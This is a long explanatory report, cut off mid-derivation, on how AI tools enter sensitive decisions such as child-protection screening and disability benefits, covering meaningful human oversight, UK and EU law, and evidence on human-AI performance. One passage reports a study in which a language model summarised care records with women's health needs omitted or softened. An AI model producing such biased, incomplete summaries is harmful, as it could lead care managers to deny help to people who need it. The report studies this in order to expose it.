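# Integrating AI into sensitive human decisions, and whether it must be morally acceptable to those concerned

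## What is being asked, and about which decisions?

Judges, doctors, benefits officers and social workers now make some of their decisions with the help of artificial intelligence software that estimates a risk, summarizes a record or suggests what to do. Research and law on this practice center on two questions. The first is what it takes for such a tool to actually inform a human decision while people with knowledge, time and authority still shape the outcome. This report calls that condition meaningful integration. The second is whether good results are enough to justify the tool, or whether the people concerned must also find its use morally acceptable.

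### A decision in a few minutes

Child protection in one large Colorado county is a clear case. Grimon and Mills (2026), who ran a randomised trial there, describe it in detail in *Better Together?*. On weekday mornings, three or four teams of about five social workers review the reports of suspected abuse or neglect received since they last met. For each report, a team has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family. The teams send one about 30 per cent of the time.

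Someone reads the full account of the hotline call aloud. Then one member of the team, usually the supervisor, opens a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child in the household, with the highest score most prominent. The score estimates how likely the agency is to remove the child from home and place them in foster care within two years. A score of 1 corresponds to a chance below half a per cent, a score of 15 to 14 per cent, and a score of 20 to 48 per cent, so even at the top of the scale removal is slightly less likely than not. The workers knew that the scale was uneven, but in their discussions they seem to have used only the score and not the percentage displayed beside it.

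The score comes from a fairly simple statistical model, which its developers fitted to about 500,000 past child referrals. They left out race, ethnicity and disability. Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's earlier dealings with child protection, and the caller's new allegation is not an input. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even when the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, in which case state law requires an investigation regardless of the score. The score may also be high for a child with a long history when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse. The county trained its workers on examples like these. The workers were free to ignore the tool, and they had to talk until they agreed unanimously.

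A decision is sensitive here if it seriously affects a person's life, health, liberty, family or livelihood and also involves a moral choice. The county's decision meets both conditions. If the team doesn't visit an abused child, the abuse may continue, and some of these children die. If it sends an investigator, the family faces an intrusion that can, in extreme cases, end with them losing a child. Data can't determine how many needless visits are worth making to find one more child in danger. Even a good estimate of risk doesn't settle whom to visit, since (as Grimon and Mills point out) the child at highest risk may not be the one whom an extra investigation would help most.

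Defining sensitive decisions by high stakes alone would make the category much wider. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, cover eight broad areas. These include border control, policing, justice and access to public benefits, but also critical infrastructure such as the water supply, where a failure can be catastrophic without anyone having to weigh one person's claim against another's. People do notice stakes. When Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, asked online participants how stressful a bad outcome would be for the person affected, a prison sentence averaged 6.3 on a seven-point scale and a meal plan 3.7. But that question measures only the severity of the outcome, not the moral choice that makes people ask who, or what, should decide.

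The stakeholders in the Colorado case are the workers who use the tool, the families they decide about, the agency that answers for the decision, and the public. These groups do not have equal standing. The agency agreed with the developers on what information the model could use, and workers could choose whether to consult the score. The public includes the teachers, police officers and doctors who must by law report suspicions and who make most of the calls. Families had no comparable role, and a family is not really one party, because a parent's wish to be left alone can conflict with a child's need for safety. Families that get neither an investigator nor any other service often never learn that somebody reported them, so they can hardly have a view about the score the team saw.

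### What the AI does in the decision

The county's tool produces scores, but it could have been designed to do less or much more. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the classic breakdown of what machines can take over from people: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. The AI Act's definition, which the European Commission repeats in its draft, is similar and lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as the outputs of an AI system.

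It is useful to separate four roles that an AI system can play in sensitive decisions. It can find or summarise information, such as by condensing ten years of case notes into a page for the morning meeting. It can score cases, as in Colorado. It can recommend an action, so the screen would show "investigate" instead of "17". Or it can decide, so a high enough score would send an investigator without a meeting. Grimon and Mills could not test this last role in the field because an algorithm-only group was neither legally nor practically feasible, so they estimated its effects by calculation.

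The boundaries between these roles are not sharp. A team that can visit fewer than a third of the families on its list may well treat a score of 19 as advice, whatever the manual calls it. The European Commission takes roughly this view. Its draft exempts developers from the strict rules for "high-risk" systems if their tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting files into fixed folders. Under the draft, a tool that scores or ranks the material does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that evaluates the specific case plays "a decisive role" and is not merely preparatory.

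Under the same draft, a tool that produces "neutral summaries" of asylum interviews can qualify as preparatory, provided it does not suggest an outcome or a next step. The evidence gives some reason to doubt that this is a safe place to draw the line, even though summaries seem harmless compared with other uses.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took real care records for 617 older people from a London local authority and made a copy of each, changing only the person's gender. He then had several language models (AI systems that generate text) summarise both versions. Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, produced noticeably different summaries for men and women. From one record it described the man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".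 In another pair, it named the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred to the woman's as "health complications". Gemma mostly left details out of the women's summaries rather than inventing them. In about 1.6 million checks for medical terms that were absent from the original record, Rickman found 18 cases across all the models.

None of those summaries recommended anything, but a care manager deciding how much help each person gets, and how soon, would form a different idea of who needs it more from each version. Rickman did not measure actual decisions, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. The problem is also not universal, since Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on his measures.

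Experiments outside sensitive decisions suggest that AI summaries influence readers' opinions. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate products before and after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The summaries shifted opinions more when people read them before the reviews, and participants often underestimated the effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that people who read an AI summary on a publicly debated issue ended up closer to its stance than people who read none. Rating products is very different from making child protection decisions, and trained workers may read more critically than online volunteers. But agencies can control the order in which workers see information. The Colorado teams heard the caller's account before they saw the score, which was the better order if the product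 experiment is any guide.

Omissions are also hard to catch afterwards. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs of an automated checker for AI-written clinical notes. The checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling a clean note from one with added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing, where 0.50 is chance. The European Commission's draft also overlooks omissions in its asylum example. The faults it names as disqualifying a summary are all additions: new facts, judgements of credibility, and links to the law. Oddly, the draft does rule out omissions for a tool that only files documents. It is stricter about summaries in court, where a system that picks out the key arguments for a judge may fall under the high-risk rules.

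### Four terms for how people and tools get on

Performance means how well a tool or a decision-maker does on a measured outcome, so the choice of outcome matters. The Colorado model's performance is measured on predicting removals. Given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model gives the removed child the higher estimated risk about 76 per cent of the time. Grimon and Mills instead judged the teams by children's later hospital visits for injuries and other possible signs of maltreatment. A model could predict removals well without improving the team's choices.

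A human in the loop is a person who takes part in each decision before it takes effect, whether or not they influence it. The Colorado teams were in the loop, and a lone clerk who pressed "confirm" on every score above 15 without opening the file would be too. The European Commission does not let a developer avoid the high-risk category just by adding a human to the process, presumably because that person may have no influence on the decision.

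Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. A team would show this bias if it sent an investigator because the screen showed 19, even though the caller had described nothing the law treats as abuse.

Algorithm aversion is the reverse fault, a preference for a human decision-maker over a machine that does as well or better. A team would show it by refusing to open the tool after seeing good evidence that it ranked families at least as well as they did. Departing from a score, which researchers call an override, doesn't prove aversion, because the team has heard the allegation, which is not available to the model. Overrides by judges don't prove it either. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, finds that judges often override algorithmic advice, but it also describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm.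 It may be impossible to tell aversion from good judgement without measuring the results.

### Acceptance, acceptability and "precondition"

Social acceptance is the fact that people approve of a use of technology or at least tolerate it. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) rightly includes mere toleration in its definition, since much technology enters public life without enthusiasm. Researchers can find out whether people accept a technology by asking them or watching what they do. In Colorado, the teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see one, although nobody penalised them for skipping it. This is decent evidence of acceptance among workers, but it provides no evidence about families.

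Moral acceptability, by contrast, concerns whether a use is morally permissible. The judgement that the county's score is morally acceptable could be mistaken even if every worker and parent in the county shared it.

Survey research blurs this distinction because it uses "acceptability" for people's judgement that a use is permissible. That judgement is still a fact about people, though it concerns their moral views and not merely what they tolerate. A survey of 589 Americans on 100 uses of AI first appeared as *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025). The journal version, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), used "acceptance" for the same moral judgements.

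Once the terms are distinguished, the claim that moral acceptability is a precondition for using AI in sensitive decisions contains three separate claims. The following sections test each one separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim that a tool must be morally acceptable may be a prediction that it will otherwise not be used, or not for long. This depends on the opinions of people who can stop the tool. Colorado's workers could have done so quietly by never opening it. Grimon and Mills note that worries about built-in bias have led some American states to hold off on such tools. But families' ignorance of the score did not prevent its use, so the prediction may hold for some stakeholders and fail for the people the decision is about.

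It may be a claim about law, that without acceptability nobody may lawfully use the tool. A statute could require the consent of those affected, or a legislature could ban a practice because it finds the practice wrong. Most rules work less directly. Under the AI Act a high-risk system is not a forbidden one, and the European Commission sums up the requirements for such systems as accurate performance, control of risks and human oversight, with no mention of approval by those affected. (Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but a later amendment moved the date for the areas discussed here to 2 December 2027.)

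Or it may be a moral claim that people ought not to use the tool without acceptability, even where it is lawful, popular with staff and effective. If "acceptable" means "permissible", the claim is true but empty, since nobody ought to do what is impermissible. It has content only if "acceptable" refers to what the people concerned think, so that the agency needs their acceptance, or their judgement that the use is right, before it may go ahead. Taebi holds that people have a moral right to be informed about a risk that others impose on them and to consent to it, though he doubts that each of them can have a veto. A parent in Colorado whose family the team scored and then left alone had no chance to exercise either right.

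## When does human involvement count as meaningful?

Imagine a woman who claims a disability benefit for an illness that varies from day to day. Suppose the law grants the benefit to people who cannot walk 50 metres on most days. A software company has trained a tool on past decisions, and it processes her form and her doctor's letter and recommends refusal. An official opens the case, sees the recommendation and approves the refusal letter.

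A human is in the loop if they take part in a decision before it takes effect. Whether their involvement is meaningful depends on what they knew, what they could have done, and what determined the AI tool's recommendation. Philosophers, regulators and courts have proposed tests for this, and the same decision can pass one test and fail another.

### Tracking and tracing

In the debate on autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed an influential philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They intended it to apply to healthcare, self-driving cars and automated decisions as well.

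They first explain why being present is not enough. A person may influence part of a process but not the part that matters morally. The person may also have too little information or too few options, as when the whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Or the person may have real influence but misjudge what the machine can do.

The account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was responsive to reasons and was their own. An agoraphobic who knows he should go out to help someone, but can't make himself do it, fails the first requirement. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process that leads to the action, and they turn the requirements into two conditions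 for control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the decision-making system, which includes the people and their screens as well as the software, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the outcome would have been different if the facts had been different in a way that matters. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies fails this test. It got its new pictures right, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

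In the benefit case, the relevant fact is whether the woman can walk 50 metres on most days. If we change that fact and the doctor's description of it, but nothing else in her file, and the recommendation stays the same, the tool isn't tracking what it should. Perhaps it learned that past officials tended to refuse people who came to their appointments alone. The decision as a whole can still track the right fact, because the official is part of the system. It does so if he reads the doctor's letter and would have granted the claim had it described more bad days, but not if he would have signed whatever the letter said.

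This holds even if the woman can walk the distance and the refusal was correct. If the refusal would have gone out whatever the facts were, it was correct only by luck. For the same reason, a good accuracy figure on past cases can't by itself show that an office has control of its tool. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do allow that a tool based on probabilities can pass, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

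Tracing means that someone can answer for what the system does. At least one person who designs or uses it must understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and likely effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An earlier choice can make someone responsible for a later outcome. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink earlier, when he was sober. Similarly, a manager who bought the benefits tool without asking how well it handles variable illness may be answerable for a refusal he never saw.

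The account is most useful for explaining how responsibility can be lost when nobody means any harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The same could easily happen in the benefits office. The company's engineers know that the tool handles variable illness badly, but they think of its output as mere advice. The official knows that his name is on the letter, but he believes the tool is reliable. Since nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, nobody is well placed to prevent the mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven care about prevention at least as much as assigning blame afterwards. They hold that users should check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that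 designers should make that check possible.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a decision just. A government could tune the tool to save money, knowing that some people would not get what they were entitled to, and a minister could openly take responsibility for it. The system would then respond to the reasons of the people who deployed it, and its effects would trace back to someone who understood them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and they count the attack as controlled and culpable.

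The account also doesn't require anyone to look at the woman's file. Someone further up the chain can meet the tracing condition, and good enough software could in principle meet the tracking condition without an official. Data protection law differs on this point, as its treatment of designers will show.

### What the person is there to do

Offices put people alongside machines for different reasons (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, *Humans in the Loop*, 2023, summarised in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). The person may be there to correct errors, justify the outcome, bear responsibility, slow the process down or act as its interface with other people, among other roles.

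These jobs need different things. To correct errors, the benefits official needs the file, enough time, and some idea of where the tool goes wrong. To give reasons, he needs to know the grounds for the refusal, which a score alone doesn't provide. To take the blame, he only needs to sign, and that is the worrying case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that it is unfair to hold people responsible for things they did not really control, and that courts may find it hard to do so where the law requires knowledge and intention. An official who is patient and clear on the phone may do the interface job well and still catch no errors. It makes little sense to ask whether his involvement is meaningful without saying which job he is supposed to do.

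Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who is a necessary part of a decision from one who can only intervene in it. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. An official is a gate if no refusal letter leaves the office until he approves it, and a switch if every letter goes out at midnight unless he stops it. Baum and Laux argue that moving from one arrangement to the other is a change in kind, although the two are neighbouring levels on the scale of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues, which makes the change look small.

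Baum and Laux dispute the view that a gate, where a person must approve each decision, protects people better than a switch, where a person can step in. Someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day is necessary to every one of those decisions but may be overseeing none of them. Baum and Laux define oversight as a kind of switch in which the organisation has systematically prepared a person to monitor the system, and that person can step in to reduce its risks substantially. Such a person may therefore protect claimants better than a bored one who has to approve every decision.

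The same person can have both roles, but this is awkward because he then has to check a process he takes part in. Baum and Laux also worry about how such a person forms his judgement. They give the example of a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the law and the case, which keeps her judgement independent of the tool. A clinician who has worked for a long time with an early-warning system in intensive care may have learned to see danger the way the system represents it. His judgement would then depend on the system even when he overrides it, which would make him a weaker check. A benefits official who has seen ten thousand recommendations might become dependent in the same way, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

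### The legal tests

A French statute of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess human behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The European Union adopted a more general version in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a benefit. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

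Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on a literal reading, one click by an official would take the woman's refusal outside it. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". Baum and Laux criticise Article 22 because, under its wording, only the presence of a human in the chain matters. Their criticism of the wording is fair, but regulators have long expected more than the text requires.

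In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed off another way around the article in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. In such cases, the agency cannot avoid the article by arguing that the bank makes the decision. The ruling matters because, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, many AI systems produce recommendations and leave the final decision to a person so that the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

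After SCHUFA, that arrangement is less safe in the EU. If an outside company scored benefit claims and officials refused nearly everyone above a certain score, the score itself might legally count as the decision. This fits Baum and Laux's observation that a person's role depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The official is necessary to the refusal but plays no part in producing the score. How strongly officials must rely on a score for it to count as a decision, and which other scores and recommendations qualify, are still open to interpretation.

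The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The statute now includes the idea of meaningful involvement, which previously appeared in guidelines.

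The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying that involvement in certain kinds of case does or does not count. A new regulation could therefore change whether the benefits official's signature counts, even if he handles cases exactly as before.

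The rewritten law is more permissive. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the UK regulator describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Health data is an exception, so much of the old restriction still applies in the disability case. To refuse the woman by machine alone, the office would need either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority.

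For the intelligence services, the same Act sets a much weaker test. Their processing counts as entirely automated only if it includes no opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence the decision. It would therefore not count as entirely automated even if a person had that opportunity every day and never used it.

For everyone else, the most detailed account of "meaningful" comes from the regulator, which was then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, says what a reviewer should do and be able to do:

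- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome, and the discretion and authority to change it
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. If an office reviews one refusal in twenty, the review can help the woman only if her refusal is among those reviewed. The review must also happen before the office applies the decision to her and while someone can still change it. The ICO adds that organisations should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

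Typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does designing the system, since designers finish their work long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. A designer who fully understands the benefits tool and accepts responsibility for it could satisfy tracing on the philosophical account, but the ICO would still consider the refusal solely automated. The philosophers are right that a designer who understands the tool may prevent more mistakes than a tired official. But the woman's illness may be unusual in a way that no designer foresaw, and only someone who looks at her case can notice that.

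In the draft's example of adequate review, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This is an easy case because the manager can understand a list of arrival times without help. A recommendation that combines years of medical and work history is much harder to check, which is presumably why the Act singles out profiling. The draft's list also leaves out time. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs the practical power to act within the time available. Even an official with full authority has very little of that power if they have only ninety seconds per file.

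These criteria are still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on them on 29 May 2026. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising under the new body, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice* reports that the ICO also plans a statutory code of practice.

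Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach, requiring that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. As Crick summarises it, overseers must know the system's limits and be alert to automation bias, and in suitable cases they must be able to ignore or overrule its output, or halt the system. The duty applies to the system itself, so it remains even when an official signs off the decision. Baum and Laux think it may therefore protect people better than Article 22 does. The duty will not apply to stand-alone systems such as benefits tools until December 2027, and it is not part of UK law.

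### The gap for assisted decisions

Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, explains that human review plays two roles in UK data protection law. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must provide it for decisions that are.

Suppose the tool had lawfully refused the woman's claim on its own. Article 22C would then entitle her to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If the official's involvement was meaningful, she has none of these specific rights. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this is so even where the AI materially influenced the outcome.

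The rule makes some sense, because the safeguards are partly meant to get a person to look at the case, and a person has already looked at hers. But information and a chance to respond are useful whoever decides, and a conscientious official can still rely on a bad recommendation. She may be able to appeal under benefits law, but she will struggle to dispute the tool's part in the refusal if she doesn't know a tool was used.

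*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people could learn "not much" about decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions because a human took part. The paper overstates the problem slightly when it says that the right of access applies only to solely automated decisions. People can ask for their personal data in any case, but they lose the entitlement to an explanation of the logic behind the decision when a human took part. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this entitlement requires organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that they cannot refuse just by invoking trade secrets.

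Each organisation initially judges for itself whether its human involvement is meaningful, and it may judge badly. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports the main finding, that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The group was small, and findings about hiring may not apply to welfare. Still, if organisations often get this wrong in good faith, some people entitled to the safeguards are not getting them.

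Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the wider problem for over a year. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), describes the law as "patchy and confused" and finds that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. In a passage that Crick quotes, the committee concludes that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. The benefits official would struggle to meet that standard, because he saw the recommendation before forming any view of the claim.

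Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee also recommended a duty to disclose the use of AI systems that significantly affect people, with a full and comprehensible explanation of what the AI is for. Because that duty would depend on the system's effects, it would apply even when a human is involved. This would fill part of the gap, since the woman would at least find out about the tool. The government had two months to reply, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

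Huq argues that existing public law already provides some protection. He relies on a 1970s ruling about schools in Tameside, England. A newly elected council had abandoned an approved plan to replace its selective grammar schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate with selection, so the education secretary doubted that the council could choose pupils for those schools in time, and he ordered it to carry out the plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The education secretary had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers' help.

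Huq argues that the same duty to inquire applies when officials decide with AI. If a tool materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and do so more thoroughly the more it relies on the tool. The benefits office would need some reason to believe that its tool handles variable illness well. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making*, a law firm's advice to councils, similarly warns that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its key data came from or how good the data is.

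This duty has an advantage over the data protection rules because it still applies when a human takes part. It also gives someone in the office a legal reason to learn what the tool can and can't do, which is half of what tracing requires.

But the duty is weak, because courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide how much to investigate. In a 2014 judgment that Huq cites, the court explained that courts will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. Paul Craig, who wrote a textbook on administrative law, questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI, and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a tool,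 facts about the tool's reliability become central to a rational decision.

Craig's position seems stronger from the claimant's side. Under Huq's version, she would have to show that the office's failure to test the tool was irrational, and a modest amount of testing might defeat her claim. Another of Huq's cases, from 2019, holds that good information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. That helps families in child protection more than people claiming a benefit with fixed rules. Public law doesn't bind private insurers or employers.

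### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

All of these tests assume that a person with the right training, information and authority can do the job. Ben Green disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues, in Crick's summary, that they often assign people functions that the evidence suggests they can't perform reliably. He calls the belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively "an uninterrogated assumption" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues).

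He also claims that such policies can do harm by offering false reassurance and creating "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the results. In the benefits office, for example, a minister who wouldn't dare to automate refusals might approve a poor tool because an official signs every letter. When the refusals turn out to be wrong, the minister can blame the official, who can blame the tool.

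The objection applies with some force to the ICO's draft criteria. They describe a reviewer's powers, training and place in the process, but none requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. The draft does call for "actual impact on the outcome", but an official who repeatedly replaced correct recommendations with wrong decisions would also meet that standard.

One reply to Green is that the rules have changed since he published his review in 2022. Newer rules go beyond putting a person in the process, and Article 14 of the AI Act even mentions automation bias. This only partly answers him, because his complaint is about what people are able to do, and requiring overseers to be aware of a bias doesn't show that awareness helps them resist it.

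It is better not to rely on a single reviewer. Crick describes an earlier article, from 2024, in which Laux looks beyond the individual reviewer to the institution's competence, information, incentives and capacity. Baum and Laux propose layers of oversight, in which one person may monitor individual decisions, an independent person reviews overall patterns, and a third checks compliance with the law. They also suggest designing systems to show where the reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In the benefits office, an independent analyst might notice that tribunals keep overturning refusals for people with variable illnesses, a pattern that no official could see from one file.

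Relying on layers means accepting much of what Green says about individual reviewers, and it still requires evidence that the layers work. It also fits badly with the UK test in the ICO's draft, under which a review of past patterns comes too late to count as meaningful involvement in the woman's case. The office gets credit for the signature on each file, which is the part Green doubts, but not for the analyst's work.

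A defender of human review could also argue, drawing on Crootof, Kaminski and Price, that correcting errors is only one of the reviewer's jobs. An official can hear the woman out, explain the refusal and answer for it without being more accurate than the tool. But the reasons he gives her should be the real reasons for the refusal. If he doesn't know why the tool recommended refusal and has formed no view of his own, he can only make up a justification afterwards. So even explaining the refusal requires him to have considered her claim himself.

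Green's objection also doesn't support removing the official and letting the tool decide, since any errors that reviewers miss would remain without them. The objection undermines the use of human review as a reason to trust a tool that an agency couldn't otherwise defend. Wilson and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that whenever someone says a decision has a human in the loop, we should ask what effect that person is supposed to have and whether any work has demonstrated it.

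## Do people decide better with AI than without it?

Hundreds of experiments have tested whether people perform better with an AI system than without it on tasks where the result can be scored. They cover only getting the decision right, which is one of the jobs a human reviewer may have.

The answer depends on whether people using AI are compared with people alone or with the AI alone. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 60 of 100 cases correctly, an AI system diagnoses 80, and doctors using the system diagnose 70. The doctors do better with the AI than without it, which researchers call augmentation. But a hospital that cared only about correct diagnoses would do better to use the system alone. Synergy means that people with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone, so here the doctors using the system would need to diagnose more than 80 cases correctly. Most experiments never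 test the AI by itself, so they can show augmentation but not synergy.

### What the pooled experiments show

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the most current synthesis. It is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that AI agents carry out and regularly update. The initial search, in June 2026, covered two databases and the studies behind twelve earlier reviews, and produced 1,759 records. The agents then followed citations to and from every qualifying paper, which had yielded 15,495 records by 26 October. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after looking for and reading the full papers.

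To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, written in English, and based on an experiment that measured how people performed alone and with generative AI. The agents extracted the average scores, their spread and the number of participants, and coded features such as the type of task. A checking agent built on another company's model agreed with 90 per cent of a sample of screening decisions and 83 per cent of the full-text decisions. It also checked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks, which they describe as a sanity check, were also small.

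The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. If people average 60 points alone and 65 with AI, and the spread in each group is 10, g is about 0.5.

Across 1,955 such results, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), which is evidence of augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 70 per cent of people without it. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, also included the AI alone. Those showed no synergy on average, because people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

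The second comparison sets the standard slightly too high because it uses whichever scored better in each experiment, the person or the AI. When the two are about equally good, luck raises the score to beat. That may explain some of the shortfall, though probably little of it in experiments where one was far ahead of the other. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The augmentation figure may also be somewhat too high, since gains were larger in smaller experiments.

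These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because more than 90 per cent of the variation in both comparisons reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The strongest predictor of a gain was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. People gained a lot from an AI that was better than they were, but not from one that was worse. The AI's lead over people was largest in decision tasks, while the two were roughly level at creating things such as text.

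People also gained more, and synergy was better, when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. People gained more when the AI explained its answer, and paid online workers gained less than other participants. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested these features one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap across studies. For example, researchers who divided the work well may also have chosen a more suitable task.

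The same three researchers' earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, pooled 370 results and found that people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of person or AI alone. Its 106 experiments mostly predate today's language models and often used simple classifiers, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The new analysis excludes such tools, so the two share almost no studies, yet the pattern is the same. The shortfall is larger in the new analysis, but that doesn't show teamwork has got worse, because 0.23 lies within the new confidence interval. For a statistical risk score like the one in Colorado, the 2024 analysis is the closer match.

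### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Simple arithmetic shows why synergy is so hard to achieve with a good AI. Suppose a tool recommends yes or no, and an official can override it. Let p be the probability that the tool is right, a the share of its errors that the official overrides, and b the share of its correct answers that she overrides. Because there are only two options, overriding an error always produces the right answer, and overriding a correct answer always produces a mistake.

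The final decision is right if the tool was right and she left it alone, which has probability p(1 − b), or if the tool was wrong and she overrode it, which has probability (1 − p)a. Therefore:

accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

She improves on the tool if this is greater than p. Subtracting p from both sides leaves (1 − p)a > pb, which means that she must rescue more cases than she spoils. Rearranging gives the condition:

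a/b > p/(1 − p)

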